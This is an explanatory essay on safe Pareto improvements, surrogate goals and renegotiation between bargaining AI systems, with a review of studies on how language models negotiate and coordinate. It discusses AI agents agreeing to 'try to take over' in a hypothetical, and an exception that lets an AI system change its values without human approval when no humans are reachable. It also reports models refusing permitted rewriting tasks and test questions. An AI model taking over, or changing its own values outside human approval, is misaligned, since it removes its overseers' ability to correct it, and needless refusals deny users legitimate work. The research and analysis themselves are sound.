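Parties who can't agree on a fair deal may still agree to make conflict less destructive. In the simulated war described earlier, both sides can make the same demands they would have made anyway, but if the talks fail, they honor the result of a simulation instead of fighting. Single combat, where two champions fight in place of their armies, is an older version of the same idea.

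A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as under their original strategies, whatever those were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out plans for work on SPIs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. He argues that the parties can benefit from an SPI without the shared idea of fairness they would need to use the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

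### Better however the game is played

It is often hard to tell whether a deal improves on no deal. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of a choice between letting Alice and Bob play chicken and giving them $5 each. The better option depends on how they would have played. If Alice is sure Bob would swerve, she may turn down a deal that would have saved them both from a crash.

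Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed SPIs in 2022 to get around this problem. In their framework, people let delegates play a game for them and have no probabilities for how the delegates will play it, but they can give the delegates a different game. The framework, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) restates, assumes that delegates never choose an action if another is better whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that delegates play two games the same way if the games are *isomorphic*, meaning that renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one game into the other. These assumptions let us match outcomes of the old game with outcomes of the new one. The new game is an SPI on the old one if every new outcome is at least as good for both players as the old outcome it matches, and at least one is better for someone.

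*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of driving, and a binding agreement turns the two answers into real actions and payments. The arrows show how the payoffs change.

| | Player 2: dare | Player 2: swerve |
|---|---|---|
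| **Player 1: dare** | (−9, −9) → (−2, −2) | (5, 1) → (5, 3) |
| **Player 1: swerve** | (1, 5) → (3, 5) | (3, 3) → (4, 4) |

The extra payoff comes from an option that player 2 would never normally choose, which is to concede and get 0 while player 1 gets 8. The players agree to use this option and share the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery that leads to a real crash with probability 5/12 and to both swerving otherwise.

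Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same as before. In both games, a player should dare only if the probability that the other will dare is less than one-sixth. Reckless players will still crash as often, but each will lose 2 instead of 9.

This method doesn't always work. Suppose that at the compute site, A either insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal or accepts the Nash deal, and B either insists on Nash or accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that two players who can commit to lotteries and to destroying some of their own payoffs can find an isomorphic improvement only if the game has at most one efficient result. This game has two, (6, 4) and (6.86, 3.43). Neither can be improved for both systems, so the rescaling must leave A's 6 and 6.86 unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so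 A still gets 0 from a clash, and by the same reasoning so does B.

Payments can solve this. If the payoffs were amounts of money, sole use by A would be worth 12, which is more than the total from either deal. The systems could use the difference to soften a clash:

| | B insists on Nash | B accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky** | (0, 0) → (3.43, 2) | (6.86, 3.43) → (6.86, 3.71) |
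| **A accepts Nash** | (6, 4) → (6.43, 4) | (6, 3.43) → (6.43, 3.71) |

A should still insist only if it is more than 87.5% sure that B will give way. So the systems can make a clash much less harmful without encouraging either one to take more risks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that players can nearly always find an improvement if they can sell outsiders a contract whose value depends on what they write down. The exceptions are essentially the games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

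DiGiovanni defines SPIs more generally. Let **p** be the list of programs that the parties use to bargain, where a program is a strategy that can depend on the other party's program. An SPI is a transformation **f** such that, for every **p** in some set of possible lists, each party's payoff from **f**(**p**) is at least as high as its payoff from **p**. This definition covers changes to the delegates' goals and to what they do after a disagreement, as well as changes to their game.

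### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an added goal that draws threats away from what an agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. That post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares the added goal to a honeypot.

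*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes how a surrogate goal would work. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business.

1. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
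2. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. This threat would cost her the same to carry out, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in to it.
3. If the agent gives in, Alice gets what she wanted, as she would have before.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

Alice has to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both threats work equally well, so DiGiovanni would make the harmless one slightly cheaper for her, with burning $99 as persuasive as spending $100 on advertisements. Bob could instead make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the real threat. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal, he would have changed how his agent responds to ordinary threats.

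A surrogate goal limits the damage to the target if talks fail, but it doesn't get the target a better deal. In the earlier example, A got a better Nash deal by threatening to damage B's hardware. If B came to object just as strongly to A deleting some worthless file, A could threaten that instead and get the same deal. But if the talks failed, A would delete the file and leave B's hardware intact.

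Bob also has to know how much Alice would lose by using each threat. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties usually won't know exactly how attractive the two threats are. If Alice would lose too much by using the surrogate threat, she will ignore it and threaten the business. If she would lose too little, Bob's bargaining position gets worse.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses the Nash solution to estimate how much worse. Suppose the threat would cost the target *T* and the threatener *C*, and has credibility *α* between 0 and 1. The disagreement point is then *α* times (−*T*, −*C*), with the target's payoff first. If the target pays *R* to avoid the threat, the two gain *αT* − *R* and *αC* + *R*. The product of these gains is largest when

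*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2.

A fully credible threat that would cost Bob $500 and Alice $100 if carried out therefore earns Alice a payment of $200. If Bob picks a surrogate that would cost Alice only $60 to threaten and carry through on, but that matters just as much to his agent, the payment rises to $220. The extra $20 may be a small price for protection against a disaster, but a badly chosen surrogate could cost Bob much more.

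### Renegotiation after a clash

The parties can also keep their goals and agree to look for a better outcome if their demands clash. DiGiovanni imagines two agents negotiating over which values to give a successor they will build together. Each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's device destroys everything.

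The agents could instead submit *renegotiation programs*, which keep the original programs as defaults:

1. Each program checks whether the other is a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the default applies, doomsday device included.
2. If both are, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%.
3. Since the demands are incompatible, each program proposes an alternative. Both propose that the agents try to take over without using doomsday devices.
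4. The proposals match, so that is what happens.

The agents still fight, but the fight is less destructive. Neither has lowered its demand or accepted the other's view of what is fair.

B may worry about losing the benefit of its threat. If a more timid A would have accepted 20% for fear of the device, B doesn't want A to demand 50% now that the device won't go off. B should therefore take part in renegotiation only if A demands the same share it would have demanded without it.

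The proposals also have to match. If A proposed a simulated war and B proposed a takeover without doomsday devices, the default would still apply, even though both alternatives would be better than doomsday. Researchers call this the *SPI selection problem*. Because it is a bargaining problem like the original one, it undermines the claim that SPIs avoid the need for agreement.

### A guaranteed minimum

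*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves the selection problem. In its example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. If they choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both get a payoff of 0.

| Slot both choose | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
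| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

The assistants can still clash even though their programs can read each other. If each side thinks the other's program probably gives way to firm demands, each will submit a firm demand for its favorite slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume only that each party does what is best given its own beliefs, not that those beliefs are accurate.

In this solution, if the programs' defaults lead to an inefficient outcome, each program announces the set of improvements on it that it would accept, instead of a single proposal. If the two sets overlap, a fixed *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

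The parties do have to use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the parties have no reason to fight over which one, because anything a party could gain from a different function, it could also gain by changing its list.

Each party still has to decide how much to accept. A party that lists more acceptable outcomes is more likely to have some in common with the other side, but a modest outcome might then be chosen over a better one that was already on both lists. Programs can avoid this by making their lists depend on each other's code. Accepting outcomes that are too good for the other side is also risky, because it gives the other side a reason to hold out for them.

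The solution starts with each party's lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this the *Pareto meet minimum*, and in the scheduling example it is 1 for each party. A party can then add outcomes that raise the other side's payoff to this minimum but no further. The other side could have got at least that much by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. If both parties do this, they get at least (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

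DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, each party would be at least as well off in expectation if it added these outcomes. The assumptions are:

- The parties know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- They submit their programs without seeing the other's choice first.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding these outcomes.
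- A party that is indifferent between two programs picks the one that is willing to renegotiate to more outcomes.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for both parties as the one the selection function would have picked never makes the final result worse for either.

They also prove that no higher minimum is possible in general. Some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions give the parties no reason to accept anything better than the minimum.

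### What this guarantees at the compute site

DiGiovanni summarizes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. In the clash at the compute site, A would get 6 by conceding to B's demand for the Nash deal, and B would get 3.43 by conceding to A's demand for the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. This suggests that A would get at least 6 and B at least 3.43, instead of 0 each.

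A and B can reach this outcome if each accepts its own rule's deal and any outcome that gives neither party more than that deal does. A then accepts up to 6.86 for itself and 3.43 for B, while B accepts up to 6 for A and 4 for itself. The best outcome that both accept gives 6 to A and 3.43 to B.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the Pareto meet minimum depends on all efficient outcomes, not just the two that the systems demanded. Giving either system sole use of the site is efficient and leaves the other with nothing, so the minimum is (0, 0), which is what the systems get from a clash anyway. The summary and the theorem give the same result only if each side demands the whole site.

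The theorem does help if a clash would be worse than surrender. If A carried out a threat to damage B's hardware, the result would be (0, −3), which the guarantee would raise to at least (0, 0). Likewise, neither agent in the doomsday example would have to end up worse off than if it had let the other choose all the successor's values.

However, many wars are better than surrender for at least one side. In the earlier war over a prize, both sides expected more from fighting than from surrendering, so the guarantee wouldn't prevent any of the war's destruction. The parties could agree on something better, such as a simulated war, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

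### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

A good fallback may make bargainers more willing to insist on the solution they prefer, just as insurance sometimes leads people to take more risks. Suppose the systems know that a clash will lead to (6, 3.43). If A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky, it gets 6.86 when B gives way and 6 when B doesn't. If A accepts Nash, it gets 6 either way. A should now insist even if there is only a tiny chance that B will give way, whereas before it had to be 87.5% sure. B should insist on Nash for the same reason.

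A could even demand the whole site without risking anything, because A can still get up to 6 under B's list. The fallback therefore has the same weakness as Stuart's rule, which gave each party whatever the other considered fair.

For any fixed pair of demands, an SPI makes no one worse off, because the fallback is at least as good as a clash. But parties that expect the fallback may choose different demands. A party might therefore agree to an SPI only if the other's demands don't rise as a result. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways to make this condition precise.

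*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. If agent A meets this condition, agent B can't weaken its own position by agreeing to take part.

*Foreknowledge independence* is harder to meet. It requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. Suppose A is 70% sure that B will accept the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal. Without a fallback, A would accept the Nash deal, because insisting on Kalai-Smorodinsky would be worth only 4.8 on average. Since A expects a fallback, it commits to insisting on Kalai-Smorodinsky against everyone. This satisfies participation independence because A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. It violates foreknowledge independence because A would have demanded less if it had known that B wouldn't take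 part. If B has no renegotiation program and insists on Nash, they clash and get (0, 0), partly because A expected an SPI.

Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for the theorem. DiGiovanni says that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the exact argument for requiring it is less clear. The example is a good reason to want it, at least while many systems may not use SPIs.

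The choice between the conditions affects when a developer should add a surrogate goal. A system that already has the goal will dislike surrogate threats, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. A developer who sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will later target a surrogate goal, has no stake in those threats and so lacks that reason for moderation.

### Counterparts who opt out

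Even if all participants keep their demands fixed, A might worry that B will refuse to take part and then bargain harder because A is willing to renegotiate. The theorem assumes that A is certain this won't happen. The argument for this assumption is that A can offer its fallback only to parties that don't bargain harder against agents like A, so B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder.

That defense requires B to respond to the details of A's program. DiGiovanni acknowledges that B might respond only to something crude, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, perhaps because B fears that doing more would make it exploitable. Another problem is that the 2024 algorithm offers the minimum to any agent that uses the same general kind of renegotiation, even one that has become more aggressive, so a counterpart has little to lose by being aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional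 would fix this but has yet to confirm it.

A also has to verify what B would have done in other circumstances, which is much harder than checking what B did. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B has raised its demands. Surrogate goals might be easier to verify. If B's developer gives B a surrogate goal and then leaves all the bargaining to it, others may only have to confirm that the goal has changed.

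### Better than the default, but best?

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the argument. Suppose that without any changes, Bob's agent would face threats to his business and sometimes give in. The argument shows that a surrogate goal is better for Bob than this default, but not that it is better than his other options. He might prefer, for example, to tell his agent to ignore every threat.

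As DiGiovanni explains, the 2022 framework compares letting the delegates play the real game with giving them one particular new game, the SPI. The SPI is better however the delegates play, but Bob may prefer a third game, and Alice may have a favorite alternative too. If both pursue their favorites, they could end up worse off than with the SPI.

One possible reply is to find a transformation that improves on any strategy, which renegotiation programs aim to do. If Bob wants his agent to ignore every threat, it can do so by default and still renegotiate if a threat is about to be carried out. Bob can then apply the improvement to his tough strategy instead of choosing between them. For surrogate goals, Oesterheld has suggested that an agent should adopt the goal before it decides on any other commitments.

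I find the first reply stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone picking the right moment.

 The second would fail if a system had already committed itself to ignoring threats.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether developers could give surrogate goals to language model agents. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user. Each has three versions: an ordinary threat, a threat by the threatener to burn an equal amount of their own money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted the agent to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one, and otherwise behave as the unmodified model did.

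They compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to respond to surrogate threats as it used to respond to ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten scenario. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
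- **A variant of the three-step procedure** uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless. In the last step, the context contains only what looks like an ordinary threat.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. They sampled 20 responses to each scenario and measured the squared difference between the two rates of giving in. Fine-tuning matched the rates best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is less reliable, because that model often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

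A surrogate goal could also have side effects. An agent that hates to see money burn might waste its user's resources on protests against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the agent could save money from burning but nobody was making a threat. They estimated how much each method changed the agent's choices:

| Method | Approximate change in the probability of acting to save the money |
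|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did about as well as before. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure overall.

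These results are encouraging about one part of the problem, because they show that a developer can make an agent treat two threats alike without changing much else. But the experiment didn't include threateners who chose between the threats, so it doesn't show that a real threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe the agent has it, and switch to threatening it. Also, the agents could only give in or refuse. If Bob could answer the advertisements with a campaign of his own, the matching response to burning money would be unclear.

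The models' ordinary behavior was also a problem. In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as real ones. The researchers had to add detailed instructions to get behavior worth copying. These models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to both the threats and the instructions.

### Ruling out improvements by accident

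Capable systems might adopt SPIs without help, since everyone stands to gain. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but worries that early systems or their developers could make it impossible first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the system can't reach any humans.

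He also wants to test whether current models would rule out SPIs through poor judgment. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or refuse an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for such tests and discusses what should count as a clear failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial work on these evaluations and a benchmark under construction, but says a staff shortage is slowing progress.

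The evidence on this question is mostly anecdotal. DiGiovanni has found current models "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of background material. If that is still true when models negotiate for users, developers can't count on them to notice that a commitment would rule out a better fallback.

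## How do today's AI systems bargain with one another?

No published study appears to have tested which bargaining solution current language models follow when the solutions lead to different deals, or what happens when two models follow different solutions. The closest evidence comes from studies that asked models to divide goods, make demands, match each other's choices without talking, or negotiate in words.

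### What models call fair

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked models to divide goods that can't be split among a few people. In an example from the paper, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. Several principles then lead to different divisions:

| Principle | First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs |
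|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) |
| Nobody prefers the other's share ("envy-free") | Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) |
| Largest smallest payoff | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) |
| Largest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) |

The first two divisions discard a good. Without lotteries, the Nash solution picks the division with the largest total, because 80 × 40 is also the largest product. Each person values the full set at 100, so the version of Kalai-Smorodinsky that maximizes the smaller fraction of that value picks (45, 65). Problems like this could therefore distinguish the two solutions, but Hosseini and Khanna's list of principles includes neither.

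GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were each given ten problems about dividing resources, taken from a 2007 study of people, 100 times per problem. People often chose equal payoffs, but the models rarely did unless the division was also envy-free. When the prompt offered a menu of divisions instead of asking for a new one, however, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal payoffs. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to maximize the total payoff. Making the model one of the recipients also changed its answers, but the same change had no significant effect on people.

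A model might therefore use one principle to draft a proposal and another to judge the proposal it receives. If so, it could reject a deal that a copy of itself had offered in good faith. The study didn't test this, because the models divided goods without anyone to bargain with. All four models date from 2024.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026), a more recent study, found the same sensitivity to wording. It cast models as recipients and asked whether their share was fair or acceptable. The criterion that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models used in their reasoning depended more on what the question asked than on the properties of the division. Models also applied stricter standards than people, and larger models and those with stronger reasoning were not reliably closer to human judgments. GPT-4's preference for the Nash product in the health scenarios described earlier may also depend on how the question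 was phrased.

### Demands for a share

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison between developers. In it, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games over 51,906 trials. In one game, two players each demand part of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played this game against each other and against copies of themselves, with five trials per pairing. Their average demands against other models ranged from 32 to 51 tokens.

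This pattern suggests that pairs of models more often left tokens unclaimed than demanded more than the total. If two models each demand 32 of the 100 tokens, 36 go unclaimed, and if each demands 51, both get nothing. But demands vary from round to round, so the averages don't show how often a pair failed to agree.

The game can't show which bargaining solution the models prefer, because the players' positions are identical and any rule that treats them alike gives each 50. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes another demand game, over a prize of 20, for four models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That game is also symmetric, and its prompt describes how the opponent thinks, so the model doesn't have to guess which rule the opponent will use.

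The nine frontier models Affonso tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. His trial counts also don't add up, since he describes 54,560 trials for the sixteen cheaper models alone. Small differences between models in his data therefore deserve little weight.

### Matching without talking

The concert game, which game theorists call Battle of the Sexes, is a better test of what happens when each side prefers a different good outcome. It is one of six games in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in February 2026 and since revised. Its 1,535 scenarios are based on published descriptions of AI risks and cover matters such as military escalation and election manipulation. Fifteen models played copies of themselves and, across all six games, chose the action with the best total outcome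 61% of the time.

In the 141 Battle of the Sexes scenarios, the copies settled on the same option 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 68%, and GPT-5 Nano did worst, at 23%.

If each copy independently chooses its own favorite with probability *q*, the two match with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 50%. To score 23% this way, GPT-5 Nano's copies would have to insist on their own favorite about 87% of the time, or give way about 87% of the time. Opus 4.5 scored above 50%, so its copies must have responded to something both could see in the scenario, such as an option that looked safer or more natural.

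AI models can coordinate by relying on something as trivial as the order in which options are listed. In the benchmark's pure coordination game, where any shared choice suits both players, models given explicit payoffs matched 85% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points, because many models had been picking the option at the top of the list. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell by only 3 to 6 points.

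Scores across the benchmark fell by 6 points on average when models played against different models instead of copies of themselves, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. But the benchmark doesn't test which bargaining solution a model prefers. It uses only symmetric games, and maximizing the total payoff, the smallest payoff or the Nash product leads to the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios, with games of chicken making up the other 10%.

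Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) studied focal points more directly in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When told to coordinate with someone else, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. The models matched or outperformed people when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans.

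Models from the same family matched one another much better than models in a mixed group did. More reasoning did not help. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first item on a shuffled list.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with conflicting interests, in which two players divide discs on a board. Each player assigns every disc to either themselves or the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gains its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired GPT-oss models with recorded choices by students. GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 points on average, and its human partner earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned as much as the larger model, but its partner earned only 18.8. Telling the larger model to be greedy barely changed either player's score.

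The larger model behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player. This is good evidence that a model can find a focal point when the board provides one, as people did in the similar experiment described earlier, but two systems bargaining over the compute site would have no board to provide one.

### Negotiating in words

Language models seem to have less trouble reaching agreement when they can talk. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and programs that maximize expected gains into the same trading game. The language models traded cautiously and accepted most offers, while the programs rejected many and the people made concessions partly out of fairness.

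Accepting most offers avoids a breakdown but often leads to a poor deal. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buyer-seller tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but had trouble finding deals that were both efficient and fair. A deal counted as good if the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum total was at least 0.20. Among deals that reach the maximum total, every split from 50–50 to about 72–28 qualifies, so the models had trouble meeting a lenient standard. Because any money one side gave up went in full to the other, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all have given an even split.

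An even split can be wasteful when the two sides have different needs. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse outcome than the pair could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often (15.9% of rounds), followed by Qwen 3.5 Flash (12.7%) and GPT-5 Mini (10.7%). The agents split equally even though they could have asked each other what they needed. People have also split chips equally when they didn't know what the chips were worth to each other.

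Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss of gains from trade is unavoidable when each side has private information. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even its strongest agents missed some of these gains. The shared-resource result is more discouraging because those agents had compatible goals and could have communicated them.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

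Designers can change features of the setting in which models interact, rather than the models themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation calls these features *cooperation infrastructure*. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a 2026 project that compared four kinds. Six models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games in which the players' interests partly conflicted. On the scale below, 0 is the outcome when every player defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

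| Mechanism | How it works | Average score in four social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | One meeting with no agreement | 0.072 |
| Reputation, long version | A new partner's record, plus the records of its past partners and their partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, short version | A new partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party act for them, depending on who else does | 0.695 |
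| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they make the change in incentives explicit, while a long record is hard to interpret. He stresses that the project tested only one or two versions of each mechanism.

Cobben and colleagues found a different ranking when they described mechanisms to six models in the prompt. A mediator raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, but contracts raised it by only 3. Their contracts bound players to particular actions instead of arranging payments. In the game of chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, and exchanging messages increased them to 26%. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight ahead. The same thing could happen in bargaining if each system took a conciliatory message as a sign that it could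 safely insist on its favorite rule.

CoopEval's high scores come from social dilemmas, so they don't show that contracts solve bargaining problems. The project's central theorem is that if all players strictly prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms can sustain that outcome. At the compute site, every deal on the frontier except the two ends meets this condition. The players would still have to choose one of these deals, and CoopEval's procedure for choosing a contract, in which agents make proposals and vote, would itself involve bargaining.

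A mediator looks more promising for this purpose, because in a symmetric game it can toss the coin for both sides. In an asymmetric game, its designer would have to give it a bargaining solution.

### Why models agree when they do

Models might agree because they learned from the same text, because developers trained them to be agreeable, or because they worked out that a deal was in their interest. These explanations lead to different predictions about systems that pursue their goals more forcefully.

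Most of the evidence for shared training data concerns matching. Models from one family choose the same focal points, and Affonso found that coordination scores varied little between developers. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites work by Bhattacharya and coauthors that traces fairness in model bargaining to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Pretraining would also explain why models tend to split quantities equally.

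Agreeableness better explains why some models accept most offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) cites a study by Vaccaro and coauthors in which agents that seemed warm reached agreement more often. This trait differs greatly between developers and can change from one release to the next. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. He also found that models that cooperated more in these games didn't consistently demand less when bargaining, so agreeableness in one kind of game is weak evidence of agreeableness in another.

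Strategic reasoning by itself often reduces cooperation. Tewolde cites Li and Shirado (2025), who observed that models optimized for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. In CoopEval, recent models defected when they met only once, whether or not they reasoned first. Wording also affects cooperation. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models made the selfish choice 91% of the time.

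*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of models with people and finds that the models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play. Fair play and equilibrium play can be opposites. In the ultimatum game, where one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a fair player offers about half, while the equilibrium is to offer almost nothing. The review cites a study in which stronger reasoning moved models toward the equilibrium.

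Agreeableness is the least likely of the three to persist in systems that pursue goals harder. *Conditional Graph Diffusion* cites evidence from Lewis and coauthors that training a negotiating model to maximize its reward destroyed the balance between the two sides' results. Competition could have a similar effect. CoopEval simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, and GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism, disappeared.

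Shared training data would still help a selfish system that wants a deal predict what the other side expects, but that data also covers the rival bargaining solutions. A selfish system would also still reason strategically, which helps systems recognize that a deal is better than a fight or that a contract is worth signing. In the same simulated population, repetition, mediation and contracts each raised the score above 0.99. This is encouraging evidence that systems can keep agreements, but not that they can choose between efficient deals.

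### The missing experiment

A direct test needs an asymmetric problem in which each bargaining solution gives a different answer. The original compute site example is flawed as a test because the Nash deal is also the only named option that gives both systems something, so a model could choose it without using the Nash solution.

The experimenter can fix this by letting A earn 3 elsewhere if the talks fail, while B still gets 0. All four solutions then pick a point on the line between sharing and sole use by A, so the experimenter can ask for a single number, the chance that the systems share. Doubling B's payoffs then shows which rules depend on the units used to measure payoffs.

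| Solution | Chance of sharing | Chance after doubling B's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75% | 75% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68% | 68% |
| Egalitarian | 90% | 64% |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 100% |

Each model would answer as A, as B and as a neutral adviser, and would predict how a model from another developer would answer. For some prompts it would give a number, and for others it would choose from options listed in random order. The experimenter would repeat the test with other payoffs, since a model might answer 75% only because it is a round number.

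Two models from different developers would then bargain by stating their demands at the same time, first without talking and then after a conversation. The main results would be how often they clashed and how much they wasted, compared with pairs of copies of the same model. If A insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and B on the Nash deal, A would get its fallback of 3 and B would get nothing.

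An experimenter could test mismatches deliberately by training or instructing some models to follow the Nash solution and others to follow Kalai-Smorodinsky. This would repeat the 2021 experiments, which used small learning agents, on systems that can explain their rule and propose a compromise. The results would show whether conversation is enough to resolve a mismatch and which side usually gives way.

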